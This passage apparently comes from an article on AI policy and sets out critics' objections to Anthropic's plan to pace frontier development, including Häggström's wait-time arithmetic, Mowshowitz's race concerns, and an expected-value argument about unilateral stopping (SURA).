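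Other critics think the plan requires far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85. He calculates that 14-day waits would add at most 84 days over six generations of models, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He also objects that Anthropic would adopt the longer wait only if its competitors had to do the same. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome.

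Mowshowitz criticizes the strategy behind the measures. He thinks Anthropic pushes other developers to race faster as well as to adopt better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because Anthropic's own practices are still so inadequate, especially since it could set an example from second place.

Häggström supports SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin replied in its defence. A simple argument against SURA, made by a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, is that stopping alone is a bad bet if the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent when Anthropic goes fast and only 60 percent when someone else does.

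That calculation leaves out the second half of SURA. Suppose that by stopping, Anthropic had a chance x of shocking everyone else into stopping too, and that a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping would then be the better choice if

$$0.95x + 0.6(1-x) > 0.8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x > 0.57$$

A company would stop on those terms only if it were very sure of its influence. But if its own chance of success were 70 percent instead of 80, it would need only a 29 percent chance of persuading the rest.
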